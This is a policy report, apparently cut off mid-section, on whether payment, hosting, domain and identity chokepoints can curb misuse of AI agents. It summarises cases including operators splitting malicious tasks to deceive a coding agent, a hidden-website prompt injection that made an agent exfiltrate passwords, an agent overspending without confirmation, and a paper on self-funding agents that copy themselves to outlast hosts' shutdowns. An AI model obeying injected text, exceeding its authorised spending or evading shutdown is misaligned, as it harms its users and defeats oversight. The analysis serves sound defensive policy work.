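# Chokepoints Against the Misuse of AI Agents: Payments, Computing, Domains and Identity

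## What is a chokepoint, and how does it differ from content monitoring?

People who commit fraud or break into computers usually rent servers, register web addresses, open accounts and collect money through companies whose other customers are mostly honest. A chokepoint is a company, or a small group of companies, that an activity depends on, that can refuse to serve it, and that is slow or costly to replace. Banks already serve as chokepoints under laws against money laundering. AI agents are AI systems that use tools and accounts to carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction. Their spread has led some researchers and officials to ask whether similar controls could limit the harm people do with them. The usual alternative is content-level monitoring, which means inspecting an agent's prompts, outputs and actions for signs of misuse.

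### A fake-shop scheme and what it buys

An invented case helps to fix the terms. A man wants to run fake online shops and sets several AI agents to work. One copies the catalogues of real retailers, another builds the websites, and another answers customers who ask where their parcels are. There are no parcels. The man is the agents' operator, the person or organisation that sets an agent running and gives it its goals. The agents supply the labour, but he has to get nearly everything else from other companies, roughly in this order:

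1. Model access. He pays a model provider, a company that offers access to an AI model over the internet. (He could instead run an open-weight model, one whose developer has published its parameters, so that anyone with the hardware can run it.)
2. Computing. The agents and the shops need servers, which he rents from a cloud or hosting company.
3. Domains. Every shop needs a web address, and a domain registrar sells those.
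4. Accounts. The agents need email addresses, phone numbers and logins for the services they use.
5. Advertising. Somebody has to visit the shops. An interviewee in the University of Virginia's *AI makes it easier to code websites including ones that scam consumers* explains that a scammer can buy social-media advertisements aimed at people who have liked a luxury brand, and has less need of unsolicited emails.
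6. Payment. To take cards, he needs a merchant account with an acquiring bank, the bank that receives card payments on a seller's behalf.
7. Cash-out. He has to move the takings to a place where he can spend them, perhaps by bank transfer, perhaps through a stablecoin, a digital token meant to hold the value of a currency.

Real networks have much the same shape. Malwarebytes' *Inside a network of 20,000+ fake shops* describes BogusBazaar, which worked like a franchise. A core team managed the servers, payment processing and shop templates, and other people used them to open individual shops. The network processed more than a million orders across 75,000 domains from 2021 onwards. It started before capable AI agents existed, so fake shops needed the same purchases when people did the work that agents now do. Malwarebytes' *More than 100,000 fake stores are out to steal your card details*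 (2026) reports that the German security company Nebty counted 118,787 ".shop" domains in a larger cluster, DoppelCart, or 2.72% of all the ".shop" domains it examined.

Every company on the list is an intermediary, a company whose service an activity passes through, but not every one is a chokepoint. An operation with over a hundred thousand domains loses little when one is taken down. A merchant account is a better candidate, since many shops may share it and none of them can take card payments without it. But it can be hard for outsiders to see which shops depend on an account. Recorded Future's *Market Opportunities and Advanced Strategies*, a report on purchase scams, finds that fake stores commonly rely on merchant accounts acquired by fraud, and that some networks disguise which account belongs to which website.

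### Refusing a customer and reading an agent's work

Each intermediary sees a different part of the scheme. The model provider can read the operator's instructions and whatever the agents write, but most of this is innocuous, because a description of a handbag reads the same whether or not the handbag exists. The acquiring bank sees none of this text, only a name, some company papers, card sales and, after a while, complaints. The complaints come late because, as Recorded Future points out, the victims authorise the payments themselves, so the sales look legitimate to card issuers until somebody discovers the deception. Once complaints arrive, the bank can close the account without knowing that the shop had no human staff.

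So a chokepoint control does not depend on understanding what an agent is doing, but it does need some ground for refusal, and the most common is identity. Companies use know your customer (KYC) checks to establish who their customers are. A bank that performs these checks can turn away a known offender, and it has a name to give the police if a new customer turns out to be one. A false identity that passes the check defeats both purposes. Volume is another difficulty. Mastercard, which has an interest because it offers a merchant-screening service to acquiring banks, warns that so many new businesses now appear that they overwhelm early checks.

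The same company can both monitor content and refuse service. A model provider that scans prompts for plans of fraud is monitoring content. If it closes an account because the customer's identity papers are forged, it is using its position as a supplier, and the closure hurts the customer only to the extent that other suppliers are unavailable. The two methods need different evidence. Scanning needs a sign of harm in the work itself, which may be faint when the harm comes from many ordinary steps combined. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, argue that content filters suit a single harmful request much better than a long sequence of actions. Scanning also exposes honest users' work to inspection, and *Beyond Training* (2026) notes that checking every query to a model raises more serious privacy problems than checking the large computing jobs that train one.

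*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) makes a related distinction between interventions on an AI system itself, such as training it to follow instructions, and shared systems outside it that shape how it interacts with the world. The paper compares the first to driver training and the second to traffic lights and speed cameras. A refusal by a bank or a registrar is of the second kind. It works the same way whichever model the agent runs on, including an open-weight model whose operator has removed the safeguards. The paper also proposes identity binding, which would link an agent or its actions to a person or company that can answer for them. In a fuller version of the idea, called "know your agent", a company checks which agent it is dealing with, whom the agent acts for and what it may do.

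### Whose agent, and who means harm

The fake-shop operator misuses his own agents. Gardhouse and colleagues put cases like his in one category of misuse. Their leading example is an espionage campaign in which a group, most likely sponsored by the Chinese state, reportedly used agents built on Anthropic's Claude models to break into computer systems. Their other category is hijacking, in which an outsider takes control of someone else's agent. Attackers did this to Google's Antigravity agent by hiding instructions in a website. The agent then collected its user's passwords and code and sent them out.

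A hijacked agent works from the accounts of an innocent person who has passed every KYC check, so an intermediary that closes those accounts punishes the victim. But the attacker still needs somewhere to receive the stolen data or money, and may have to buy that from a company that can refuse.

Agents also do harm that nobody intended. A *Washington Post* journalist found that OpenAI's Operator agent had spent $31 on a dozen eggs, including a $3 priority fee and a $3 tip, without asking for confirmation. Gardhouse and colleagues treat such failures as performance problems, not misuse. A spending limit might have stopped the egg purchase, and nobody would have looked for another bank to get around it. Chokepoints against misuse have to work on people who want the harm and will try to replace any service that cuts them off.

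### From gatekeepers to network hubs

Legal work on this problem long predates AI agents. Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, asked when the law should penalise people who did not commit an offence but could have prevented it, such as the accountants and lawyers of a fraudulent company. He called one form of this gatekeeper liability, which falls on private parties who can disrupt misconduct by withholding their cooperation. The economic case for applying it online is that intermediaries are much easier to find than offenders. MacCarthy (2010), in *Payment Intermediaries & Online Liability*, reports the usual form of the argument, which is that intermediaries are the "least-cost avoider" of the harm because they are best placed to watch their own systems.

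Kraakman would make a bystander with some leverage a gatekeeper only under four conditions, which Zittrain (2006) sets out in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*. First, the misconduct must be serious, and practicable penalties on the wrongdoer must fail to deter it. Second, private incentives to prevent it must be missing or too weak. Third, the gatekeeper must be able to prevent it reliably, regardless of the wrongdoer's preferences and market alternatives. Fourth, legal rules must be able to induce the gatekeeper to detect it at reasonable cost. Kraakman also considered the burden on innocent third parties. For the fake shops, the condition about market alternatives is the hardest to meet. If twenty other banks would take the operator's business next week, a duty on the first bank adds paperwork but does little to stop the shops.

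Zittrain also adopts Kraakman's distinction between bouncers and chaperones, which resembles the one between chokepoints and content monitoring. Bouncers refuse to deal with parties who fail a simple test. Chaperones have a deep, continuing relationship with a client and monitor its conduct. (Kraakman's whistleblowers, who alert the authorities, can belong to either system.) Chaperoning requires far more knowledge. For example, a company that hosted online discussions in the 1990s could have kept out defamation only by judging whether what its subscribers wrote was true.

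Two American court cases from the 1990s show that monitoring content could increase a company's legal exposure. In 1991 a court treated the online service CompuServe as a mere distributor because the court believed the company could not screen what its users uploaded, and CompuServe escaped liability for an allegedly defamatory newsletter. In 1995 another court held Prodigy, a family-oriented service that did screen its users' messages, to the stricter standard of a publisher. Congress overrode the Prodigy decision by statute the following year, but companies can again have an incentive not to monitor content wherever the law ties responsibility to knowledge.

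Gatekeeping also fails when there is no gatekeeper. Zittrain observed that the newer file-sharing programs had no central website or service that a court could shut down, and he expected regulators to turn to the software's developers instead. Open-weight models create the same problem for agents. *Beyond Training* reports a proposal that cloud companies perform KYC checks on developers of advanced AI, like those banks perform on their customers. It also reports the objection that capable open-weight models make this chokepoint partly obsolete.

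Over the same period, regulators gave more of this work to very large firms. *The New Gatekeepers*, a 2020 law review article, describes American agencies requiring technology companies, banks, oil companies and drug makers to police the businesses they deal with. A client whose accountant refuses to sign its report may find another accountant, but a business dropped by a dominant platform or bank may have nowhere else to go, so the threat to drop it carries weight. The article also warns that a badly designed scheme of this kind gives private companies enforcement power with little accountability.

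*Weaponised interdependence*, by the political scientists Farrell and Newman (2019), examines how states coerce other states through economic networks, and why some companies in those networks become so hard to avoid. They argue that such networks tend to grow unequal. A newcomer gains most by joining the service that everybody else already uses, which makes that service more useful still, and eventually leaving becomes impractical for any single user. Their main example is SWIFT, the cooperative that carries payment instructions between banks. In 1977 about 500 firms in 22 countries used it. By 2016 it linked about 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries and carried over 6.5 billion messages a year. Its founders wanted a faster replacement for the telex and did not plan to build an instrument of state power.

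Whoever has authority over such a hub can gain two advantages. Farrell and Newman call the ability to collect information from what passes through it the "panopticon effect", after Jeremy Bentham's design for a building where a few people could observe everyone else. They call the ability to limit or penalise use of the hub the "chokepoint effect". A state can have one without the other, because it needs both legal authority over the hub and domestic institutions that permit it to use the hub in that way. By their account, the United States and its allies, acting together, could use financial messaging both to collect information and to block access. The United States could also make internet companies hand over information, but it lacked the domestic institutions to make them shut another country out.

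Both effects bear on the fake shops. A card network that sees sales at thousands of merchants may notice a pattern that no single bank could, and may be able to act on it. But the theory carries over imperfectly. Farrell and Newman offer their two case histories as a test of plausibility, and they exempt markets in which many suppliers sell a commodity and nobody needs a shared network. Some rented computing may resemble those markets more than it resembles SWIFT. The targets they discuss are also mostly governments and large institutions, which cannot easily hide who they are, whereas a fake shop can apply to the bank again under a new name.

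### The argument for finance

*Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?*, a 2025 post by Peter Denton on the Bank of England's staff blog, applies this reasoning directly to agents. Denton works on payments at the Bank, but the views are his own and not necessarily the Bank's. He starts with computing power, which many proposals for governing AI treat as the natural place for control because it is detectable, excludable, quantifiable and supplied by a concentrated industry. Those proposals mostly concern the training of models. Denton argues that, once a model is in use, finance has the same four properties. Payments come in amounts that a rule can limit. They run through a fairly small number of banks, card networks and messaging systems, which can see a transaction and refuse it. Laws on money laundering and sanctions already require these firms to do both. In his view,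 imperfect enforcement is enough if it makes unwanted behaviour sufficiently difficult.

He adds that control over money is reversible. An authority can grant an agent financial access, restrict it and later restore it, and he sketches several rules for doing so. He answers the objection that agents could use cryptocurrency by arguing that most meaningful economic activity still touches the regulated system, so authorities can still control the places where people exchange crypto for ordinary money. He expects exchanges and stablecoin issuers to become hubs too, though he concedes that crypto might stay decentralised.

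The argument is clear but has no measurements to support it, and it fits some agents better than others. Denton mainly has in mind agents that can spend money themselves, and he even says that an AI system without financial access cannot act at a meaningful scale in today's economy. But the agents in the fake-shop case may never hold any money. Their operator pays the bills and collects the takings, in his own name or a stolen one, so a rule about wallets that agents control would not cover him, though the ordinary checks on merchants might still catch him. A payment network also has fewer transactions to refuse when spies want documents rather than money from their victims, although the spies may still have to pay for servers.

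How much chokepoints can reduce the misuse of agents therefore depends on two factual questions. The first is where misuse has to go through only a few providers, and which of those providers an offender cannot quickly replace. The second is whether refusing service at those points prevents more harm, with less burden on honest users, than inspecting what agents say and do.

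## Which kinds of agent misuse depend on outside companies?

The man with the fake shops needs many suppliers because strangers have to find him, believe him and pay him. A spy who breaks into a ministry's computers doesn't need his victim to do any of these things, so he can manage with fewer suppliers, and he can sometimes steal what he would otherwise rent. Cases from 2025 and 2026 show in some detail which suppliers different offenders needed.

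### Break-ins with rented models and free tools

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected the Chinese espionage campaign that Gardhouse and colleagues cite. The group behind it was using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports roughly 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and confirms a handful of successful intrusions. People picked the targets and approved the riskier steps, while the agents did an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work, from scanning networks to sorting the stolen data.

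The group depended on Anthropic for its model but needed almost no outside company for its tools, which were mostly open-source programs for testing security, such as network scanners and password crackers. It wrote its own software to connect them to Claude. Once inside a network, the agents collected passwords and certificates and tried them on other systems. The group also needed computers to run the operation, but Anthropic does not explain how the group obtained them or paid for its Claude accounts. The operators pretended to work for security firms and gave Claude small tasks that each looked legitimate. This deception worked until the sustained activity triggered Anthropic's detection systems. Over the next ten days, Anthropic mapped the operation, banned accounts and warned victims.

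In the second case, an attacker broke into a string of Mexican government bodies between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026. Check Point's *AI attacks are no longer experimental* describes one operator and nine agencies. Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government* attributes the campaign to a small group, and Paganini (2026), in *Claude code abused to steal 150GB in cyberattack on Mexican agencies*, gives an earlier count of ten agencies and a financial institution. TechNadu's *Claude Code Weaponized in Mexican Government Cyberattack, Exposing Roughly 195 Million Identities* reports that the attacker used a commercial Claude subscription. The attacker also passed stolen data to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 for analysis. The stolen data included 195 million identities with tax records and 15.5 million vehicle records. Claude also supplied tools that a criminal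 might once have had to buy. SecurityWeek describes a 17,000-line program that the model wrote and repeatedly refined using the attacker's feedback.

The security company Gambit discovered the campaign when it recovered materials from servers the attacker controlled. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* dates the recovery to late February 2026, when the attacker already had the data.

The third case is a wave of attacks by many different people. In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, a blog post about attacks it had seen since September. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the attackers used "agentic offensive frameworks", which are programs that steer AI agents through a break-in. Security testers built these frameworks for authorised work, but attackers combined them with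 cheap open-weight models or with illegally resold access to hosted ones. Artex, the framework currently getting the most attention, was reportedly used in an attack on the European Commission in October.

These attacks cost very little. YAC News' *AI tool ARTEX hacked GitLab in 35 minutes, Dutch NCSC says* (2026) reports a laboratory test in which the Dutch cyber security centre used Artex to take over an outdated server for €2. The frameworks are also hard to withdraw. The security company ThreatBook discontinued the free version of its tool CyberStrikeAI after attackers abused it, but independent copies are still available, according to The Hacker News' *ThreatBook Kills Open-Source Version of CyberStrikeAI* (2026).

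The NCSC learned of the attacks from organisations in several sectors. The frameworks produce a lot of conspicuous network activity, so defenders can spot them easily, though the agency warns that later ones may be stealthier. Faisal (2026) reports in *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* that some attacks caused downtime and others gave the attackers a foothold in the network for later use. Theft was therefore not always the immediate result, though the resold model access may have been stolen.

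A model provider, a security company and the victims made these three discoveries, and each saw only part of what happened. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) explains why this is usual. Victims can't see which account is behind an attack, and the model provider can't see what that account's agent does elsewhere. The paper's example is a 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face contained the attack, while OpenAI separately noticed odd activity in one of its own evaluations. It became clear that OpenAI's agent was responsible only when the two investigations connected. A supplier that could refuse a dangerous customer may therefore not know which customer to refuse.

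### Extortion, fraud and influence

People who hack for money sometimes avoid paying even for the AI model. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, including attacks by several suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding money to keep it private. One affiliate used ten servers in Amazon's cloud to download 1.8 million Android apps and search for passwords and keys that developers had left in them. The affiliates also broke into companies and stole their API keys, which are codes that let a program use a paid service. They used one stolen key to run further attacks for about three weeks. A political hacker who attacked European parties and media used only stolen keys for a month and broke into at least 14 of 42 targets.

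An attacker with a stolen key works at the victim's expense and under the victim's name, so identity checks fail, as they do with a hijacked agent. But an extortionist still has to collect the money. Another actor in the same report, a Russian speaker, stole about 26 gigabytes of data from one company and tried to get between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for it, either from the company or from buyers on criminal forums.

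The clearest fraud case is a network of more than 20 dating apps run by a studio in China. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic counted more than 4,700 AI personas talking with at least 25,000 people, all of whom had been told that everyone on the service was human. Users spent in-app coins to keep talking. About a quarter of the profiles belonged to real people, whom the studio paid to make the video calls the AI could not. The business needed Apple's and Google's app stores to reach users, payment processors to collect from them, domains, and access to models from several providers, some of it through resellers. Its instructions to Claude looked like those of an ordinary companion app, and no single conversation revealed the deception or the charges. The app stores and payment processors could still have cut off part of its income.

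Influence campaigns can be hard to detect through payments. A French advertising agency, LKM Company, ran about 70 websites posing as news outlets, each with a matching account on X, and used more than 250 other accounts to comment on the articles. It registered the domains within ten weeks and put all the sites on shared hosting, which later allowed Anthropic to link them to one customer. A Turkish company sold a similar service in Malaysia using about a thousand fake accounts. Both companies took money from clients rather than from their audiences, and a client's payment to an advertising agency looks much like any other.

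These cases are a biased sample. Anthropic sees only what people do with its own models, and it describes the cases as the most notable it found, not typical ones. An intruder who runs an open-weight model on his own hardware would not appear in its reports. Chocron and colleagues argue that even malicious operators favour hosted models because they are easier to use and more capable, but their examples include the Claude Code campaign and the Mexican one, which have the same bias. The NCSC's mention of cheap open models suggests that attackers already depend less on hosted models than the providers' cases imply.

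### A map of misuse and services

The table below extends these cases to each kind of misuse. "Essential" means the offender cannot finish without the service, whoever supplies it. "Useful" means the service saves the offender labour or widens their reach, but they have some substitute. An essential service is not necessarily a chokepoint, because many companies may offer it. The row for hosted models excludes open-weight models that offenders run themselves.

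| Service | Consumer fraud | Extortion after intrusion | Espionage and sabotage | Fake accounts and influence | Market manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model | Useful: cheap conversation at scale, but open-weight models can also chat | Useful: speeds up break-ins, but attackers also use open-weight models | Useful: a few people can attack many targets, but a state can run its own model | Useful: fills websites quickly, but weaker models can write posts | Useful: can write rumours or plan trades, as can other models |
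| Rented computing | Useful: shops and apps need servers, a scam by message does not | Useful: runs large searches, but victims' machines can also hold stolen data | Useful: disposable servers deliver malware, but a state may own some | Useful: fake news sites need hosting, social media posts do not | Unnecessary: one computer can post rumours and place orders |
| Domains | Useful: a shop needs an address, a scam inside a messaging service does not | Useful: helps to trick staff, but a stolen password may be enough | Useful: imitates trusted organisations, but some break-ins need no lure | Useful: makes an invented newspaper look real | Useful: gives a false story a source |
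| Accounts | Essential: the offender must reach victims through some platform, store or phone service | Useful: stolen logins can replace new accounts | Useful: stolen logins can replace new accounts | Essential: invented people need profiles where the audience is | Essential: trading requires a broker or exchange |
| Advertising | Useful: brings in strangers, as search results also can | Unnecessary: the attacker chooses the victims | Unnecessary: the attacker chooses the victims | Useful: widens a campaign's reach | Useful: spreads a rumour to more buyers |
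| A way to take payment | Essential: victims must be able to pay | Essential: a ransom or a buyer's money has to arrive somewhere | Unnecessary: the victim pays nothing | Unnecessary: the audience pays nothing | Unnecessary: the profit comes from trades |
| Cash-out | Essential: takings are worthless until he can spend them | Essential: the same holds for a ransom | Unnecessary: there are no takings | Useful: hired firms bank their fees, states need not | Essential: profits stay in the trading account until he withdraws them |

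The column on market manipulation rests on reasoning, since none of these cases includes a manipulated market. Suppose somebody has agents spread a false takeover story about a small company whose shares he owns. He can profit only by selling those shares, which requires an account with a broker, who has to know who he is. The closest evidence concerns the Russian-speaking extortionist. According to Anthropic, he used bots to open accounts at exchanges and marketplaces, with automated steps to get through their identity checks, and stored the verified accounts for later operations. Identity checks at brokers and exchanges are therefore the obvious place for a control, but offenders are already trying to get past them.

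As with the fake shops, most reasons in the table would have been the same before AI agents. This fits the NCSC's view in *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) that AI will probably not change what hostile actors want but is highly likely to make them faster and more efficient.

### Why payment controls reach fraud and miss espionage

An offender may pay for what he needs at the start of a scheme or collect money at the end. A spy's scheme involves only the first kind of payment. He wants documents, and his government pays him a salary that no foreign bank has reason to question. Sabotage doesn't bring in money either. During the Mexican campaign, the attacker also tried to reach the control systems of a municipal water utility. VPN Central's *Hackers used Claude AI to identify OT systems* reports that the attempt failed. Success would have caused damage without producing a payment for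 anyone to block.

That leaves the payments at the start, which are small and look innocent. Thousands of software developers pay for a Claude subscription and a rented server every month, so a payment firm could refuse a spy's payments only if it already knew he was a spy. If it did refuse, he could turn to free tools, stolen keys, his government's servers or hacked computers. The Russian espionage group in Anthropic's report still registered domains and used disposable hosting, and had agents do both. So espionage does use outside companies, but mostly ones that can be replaced quickly.

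Fraud depends on outside companies because the victim's money starts out beyond the offender's control, usually in a bank account or on a card, so at least one regulated firm handles it first. The offender then has to receive the money under some name and move it to where he can spend it. He can take stablecoins, gift cards or goods instead of dollars, but somebody has to accept those. Each step adds a company that might refuse, and he cannot avoid all of them without giving up the money. Stolen API keys don't help him here because they only cover his costs and bring him no income.

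Extortion depends partly on outside companies. A ransom paid in cryptocurrency avoids card networks, and the victim may prefer to pay quietly, so no bank receives a complaint. But the offender still has to convert the cryptocurrency into something useful. A hacker with a political aim, like the one who used stolen keys, can skip this step because his purpose is to publish the data.

### What the fraud figures count

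If payment controls mainly affect fraud, it matters how much fraud involves AI. *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, a commentary from the British defence and security institute RUSI, quotes the latest official British figure. In its 2025–26 assessment, Report Fraud, the national reporting agency, recorded a 370% increase in reports that actively identified AI as enabling the fraud.

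That is 4.7 times as many reports as the year before, but the percentage is given without the underlying counts, so the rise could be from 100 to 470 or from 10,000 to 47,000. The percentage also doesn't show AI's share of all fraud.

The count depends on what people notice. Someone who spent money on one of the dating apps believed that the person writing back was human, and would have had no reason to mention AI in a complaint. Others may suspect AI when a person wrote an unusually good message. As AI fraud gets more news coverage, both victims and the staff who record their reports may mention AI more often, even if fraudsters use it no more than before. The figure is decent evidence that recorded concern is growing fast, but weaker evidence that fraudsters are using AI more. It cannot measure how much money AI helped them take.

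"Enabler" also covers very different roles. After the British shoe brand Russell & Bromley lost its website in 2026, fraudsters set up copies to target its former customers. RUSI cites a finding that ChatGPT included some of these copies in its shopping answers. A victim reporting the fraud could fairly name AI as an enabler, even though the victim was the one using it and the fraudsters may have built the sites by hand. The same category could include a cloned voice, a chatbot that wrote one email, and an agent that ran a whole shop. Judging a chokepoint would require other details about each report, such as which bank received the money and which company hosted the site.

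### Agents that would pay for themselves

All the offenders so far are people, and in most of these schemes they keep or spend the money. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) considers an agent that would earn its own income and use it to keep running, without a human sponsor. Qu, Zhao and colleagues define it as an agent that works without supervision, gets and spends its own resources, survives by moving or copying itself, and adapts when conditions change. They expect developers to build such agents for profit or as open-ended experiments, so the agent need not be fraudulent. But if it did cause harm and its developer had disappeared, refusing it service might be one of the few ways left to stop it.

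The paper describes agents at four levels. An ordinary agent at the first level uses accounts, computing and payment methods that belong to its sponsor, who can switch it off. At the second level the agent pays its own expenses, so its expected revenue must cover model use, other tools, rented computing, transaction fees and failed attempts. It still runs on a particular host, which can shut it down however much money it has. Qu and colleagues call this dependence on the host a choke point. At the third level the agent gets around it by renting new servers and starting copies of itself. The copies persist as a group if new ones start faster than existing ones are removed. Hosts could slow the starts by asking new customers for identification, and quicker handling of abuse reports could speed up removals. At the fourth level the agent can also rewrite its own code and methods when platforms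 act against it.

Such an agent would need more outside companies than a spy does. It would need a model provider, a cloud host and a source of paid work, perhaps a freelance marketplace. It has no legal identity, so it can't open a bank account. The paper predicts that it would instead hold cryptocurrency in a wallet it controls with a cryptographic key, and buy from companies that accept cryptocurrency, as some services that resell access to many models already do. If those companies began to verify their customers' identities, the agent would need a person to stand in for it.

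The abilities an agent would need to support itself exist in separate systems. Agents have completed large programming projects with little guidance, including a C compiler of 100,000 lines. Qu and colleagues also cite a report of an agent that published over 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. They mention another system that costs about a dollar an hour to run in some configurations, or $168 for a full week. An agent with that income and running cost would have about $32 a week left for other expenses. This comparison is only illustrative, because the figures come from different systems. The blog income also depended on a platform that had to pay it out to somebody.

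The paper infers from the separate parts that a self-sustaining agent is a near-term possibility, but it does not demonstrate the combination and concedes that there is limited evidence of agents supporting themselves for long periods. As a reason for caution, it cites a 2025 test in which leading agents completed only 2.5% of freelance projects. That result is dated, because agents have become much more capable since then. Better work would raise revenue, but it would not by itself show that an agent could keep its accounts open or replace its servers faster than hosting companies shut them down.

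The paper also compares ways to divide the money between the agent's copies and its developer. The copies could each keep what they earn, share one wallet with the developer, or pay the developer a portion of their surplus. The paper predicts that the last two arrangements will appear first because developers want a return. With a shared wallet, the developer can cut off the copies' funding by withdrawing the money. In both of the last two arrangements, some of the income goes to a person, who has to cash it out like anyone else.

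## How can a real bottleneck be told from a crowded market?

Researchers can measure how many companies will serve an offender and how quickly he can replace one that drops him. A particularly thorough study, *Click Trajectories* (2011) by Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues, followed spam advertisements from the email to the delivered parcel and recorded which companies had helped along the way.

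### From a spam email to a bank in Baku

The team collected nearly a billion web links from spam sent between August and October 2010. Some links came from outside partners, including anti-spam companies, and others from infected computers that the team ran. Its software visited the domains behind 98% of the links and recorded who had registered each domain and who hosted the site. The team then focused on shops selling medicines, imitation luxury goods or pirated software. These shops used about 69,000 domains but belonged to only 45 affiliate programs. An affiliate program supplies the shop, takes the payment and arranges delivery, while independent advertisers send the spam for a commission, typically 30 to 50% of each sale.

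A website does not show which bank its seller uses, so the researchers attempted 120 purchases, each with a new prepaid Visa card. Of these, 76 were authorised and 56 settled, and the card records identified the acquiring bank. In the paper's main example, a spam message of 27 October led to a shop with a Russian domain and a web server in Brazil. The checkout page ran on a computer in Turkey, and a bank in Baku, Azerbaijan, received the payment. The pills arrived ten days later from Chennai, India.

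The team found some concentration at every stage, but the stages differed greatly in how easily a seller could go elsewhere:

| Service | Concentration in the study | Alternatives | Price and delay of a replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domains | One Russian registrar, NauNet, had almost 40% of the domains | About 900 accredited registrars | Under $1 each in bulk, with little delay |
| Hosting | One Romanian company had over 10% of the web servers | Thousands of hosting companies and millions of hacked computers | From about $30 a month, on demand |
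| Goods | 13 suppliers shipped the physical products | Probably plentiful | No figure |
| Card payments | Three banks served over 95% of the goods | Few banks willing to take the risk | Set-up fees and usually a wait of days or weeks |

NauNet's share was not a serious weakness, because a seller who lost a domain could buy another from a different registrar for less than a dollar. The number of providers in use is also a poor guide to whether a bottleneck exists. The team counted 13 suppliers and 13 banks but saw a bottleneck only at the banks.

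Banks are harder to replace because a seller who wants a merchant account has to satisfy the bank, the card network and usually a payment processor. Some processors let sellers use an account in the processor's name, but the researchers found none that would do this in less than five days. These processors also hold back part of the seller's revenue in case of trouble. A seller who wants Western customers also has to accept Visa or Mastercard.

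The team kept buying from the main programs for four months. Many programs still used the same bank. Most of those that switched moved to another bank already on the list, and only one new bank appeared, also in Azerbaijan. This supports the view that few banks wanted the business. It is weaker evidence about how sellers would cope with closures, because the team observed these moves without closing any accounts.

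The 95% figure is a share of spam volume, not of sales, and the team did not buy from every domain. It assumed that all the shops in a program used the same bank, and its purchases confirmed this with two exceptions. A few large programs sent much of the spam. RX-Promotion and Mailien together accounted for about 48% of it, and both used the bank in Baku. A bank in St Kitts and Nevis ranked high mainly because one organisation, ZedCash, ran most of the brands selling imitation and herbal goods.

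### Why crime clusters

*Concentrating Correctly on Cybercrime Concentration* (Clayton, Moore and Christin, 2015) reviews many findings of this kind and warns that crime can cluster for reasons that are of little use to defenders. There may be few offenders. In 2007 and 2008 one gang sent about two-thirds of all phishing links, so its technical habits looked typical of phishing even though hardly anyone else shared them. Clusters can also form because careful hosting companies remove criminal sites and careless ones don't. The surviving sites pile up at the careless companies even if nobody chose them for that reason. Other clusters exist only in the data. PhishTank, a public list of phishing sites, contained about 40% of all phishing addresses but every one that imitated PayPal, so a study that relied on it would overstate PayPal's share of phishing.

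Clayton and colleagues therefore suggest four checks before anyone proposes an intervention. The concentration must be real, it must have a structural cause, offenders must find it hard to switch to an alternative, and someone must be able and willing to act. NauNet probably fails the third check. If criminals use a registrar only because it is cheap, its refusal to serve them raises their costs slightly and scatters them among its competitors, where investigators may find them harder to track. The banks do better on this check, since criminal websites have difficulty getting paid by card.

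The fourth check is awkward even for banks. Levchenko and colleagues doubted that pressure on banks abroad would work quickly, and the sales may have been legal in those banks' countries. They proposed instead that American card issuers refuse certain kinds of online payment to a list of banks. Each card payment carries a code for the type of goods, and in the test purchases most pharmacies and all software sellers used the right one. The researchers suggest they did so because Visa imposed heavy fines for disguising risky sales. American issuers had already blocked some online gambling payments in a similar way, though the team expected considerable political difficulty in extending this to spam.

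Unlike the fake shops run by agents, the spam shops usually delivered, and 49 of the 56 settled purchases arrived. Customers who receive nothing have more reason to complain to their bank, so a shop that ships nothing should give its own bank grounds to close its account sooner. However, such a shop may also plan to take the money and leave before the complaints come in.

### What losing a supplier costs

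Levchenko and colleagues judge an intervention by the defender's cost of carrying it out and by its impact on the offender's business. They divide the impact into two parts:

**impact = cost of a replacement + revenue lost while getting it**

They could not put precise figures on these, but an invented example shows how to calculate the cost of a closure. A scheme earns $500 a day after running costs, and a new merchant account costs $5,000 and takes seven days to obtain. Each time the bank closes an account, the operator pays $5,000 for another and loses 7 × $500 = $3,500 while he waits, for a total of $8,500.

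The new account has to stay open ten days to earn back the $5,000 it cost. If banks usually close his accounts sooner than that, he loses money on them and has good reason to stop. If they take longer, he can continue but earns less. An account that lasts 30 days brings in $15,000, or $10,000 after he has paid for it. Including the seven-day wait, that takes 37 days, so his average income falls from $500 a day to about $270.

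Now suppose he loses a domain, which costs $1 and takes ten minutes to replace. He misses about $3.50 of income in that time, so he loses about $4.50 in total. The new domain pays for itself in three minutes. A registrar would have to suspend roughly 1,900 domains, one after another, to cost him as much as closing one merchant account.

In the same example, if closing an account costs the defender $500 in staff time and test purchases, the operator loses $17 for every dollar the defender spends. If having a domain suspended costs $5, the operator loses only about 90 cents per dollar, so the defender spends more than the operator loses, even though each suspension is cheap.

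Real merchant accounts can be harder on an offender than this. *Framing Dependencies Introduced by Underground Commoditization*, a 2015 survey of research on criminal markets by Thomas, Huang and colleagues, reports that banks charge high-risk sellers 10 to 20% of each transaction, require capital in advance, and hold back 20% of revenue for 30 to 90 days. If the scheme sells $1,000 a day and clears $500, the bank holds back $200 and the operator has only $300 a day in hand. If the bank keeps the held money when it closes the account, the account has to last nearly 17 days to pay for itself.

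But an operator can prepare for closure by keeping a spare account at another bank, which avoids the seven-day wait and cuts the cost of a closure from $8,500 to $5,000. *Click Trajectories* suggests that some operators do this. When one of the team's later orders failed at a program called DrugRevenue, the program promptly retried it through two other banks.

### Detection against replacement

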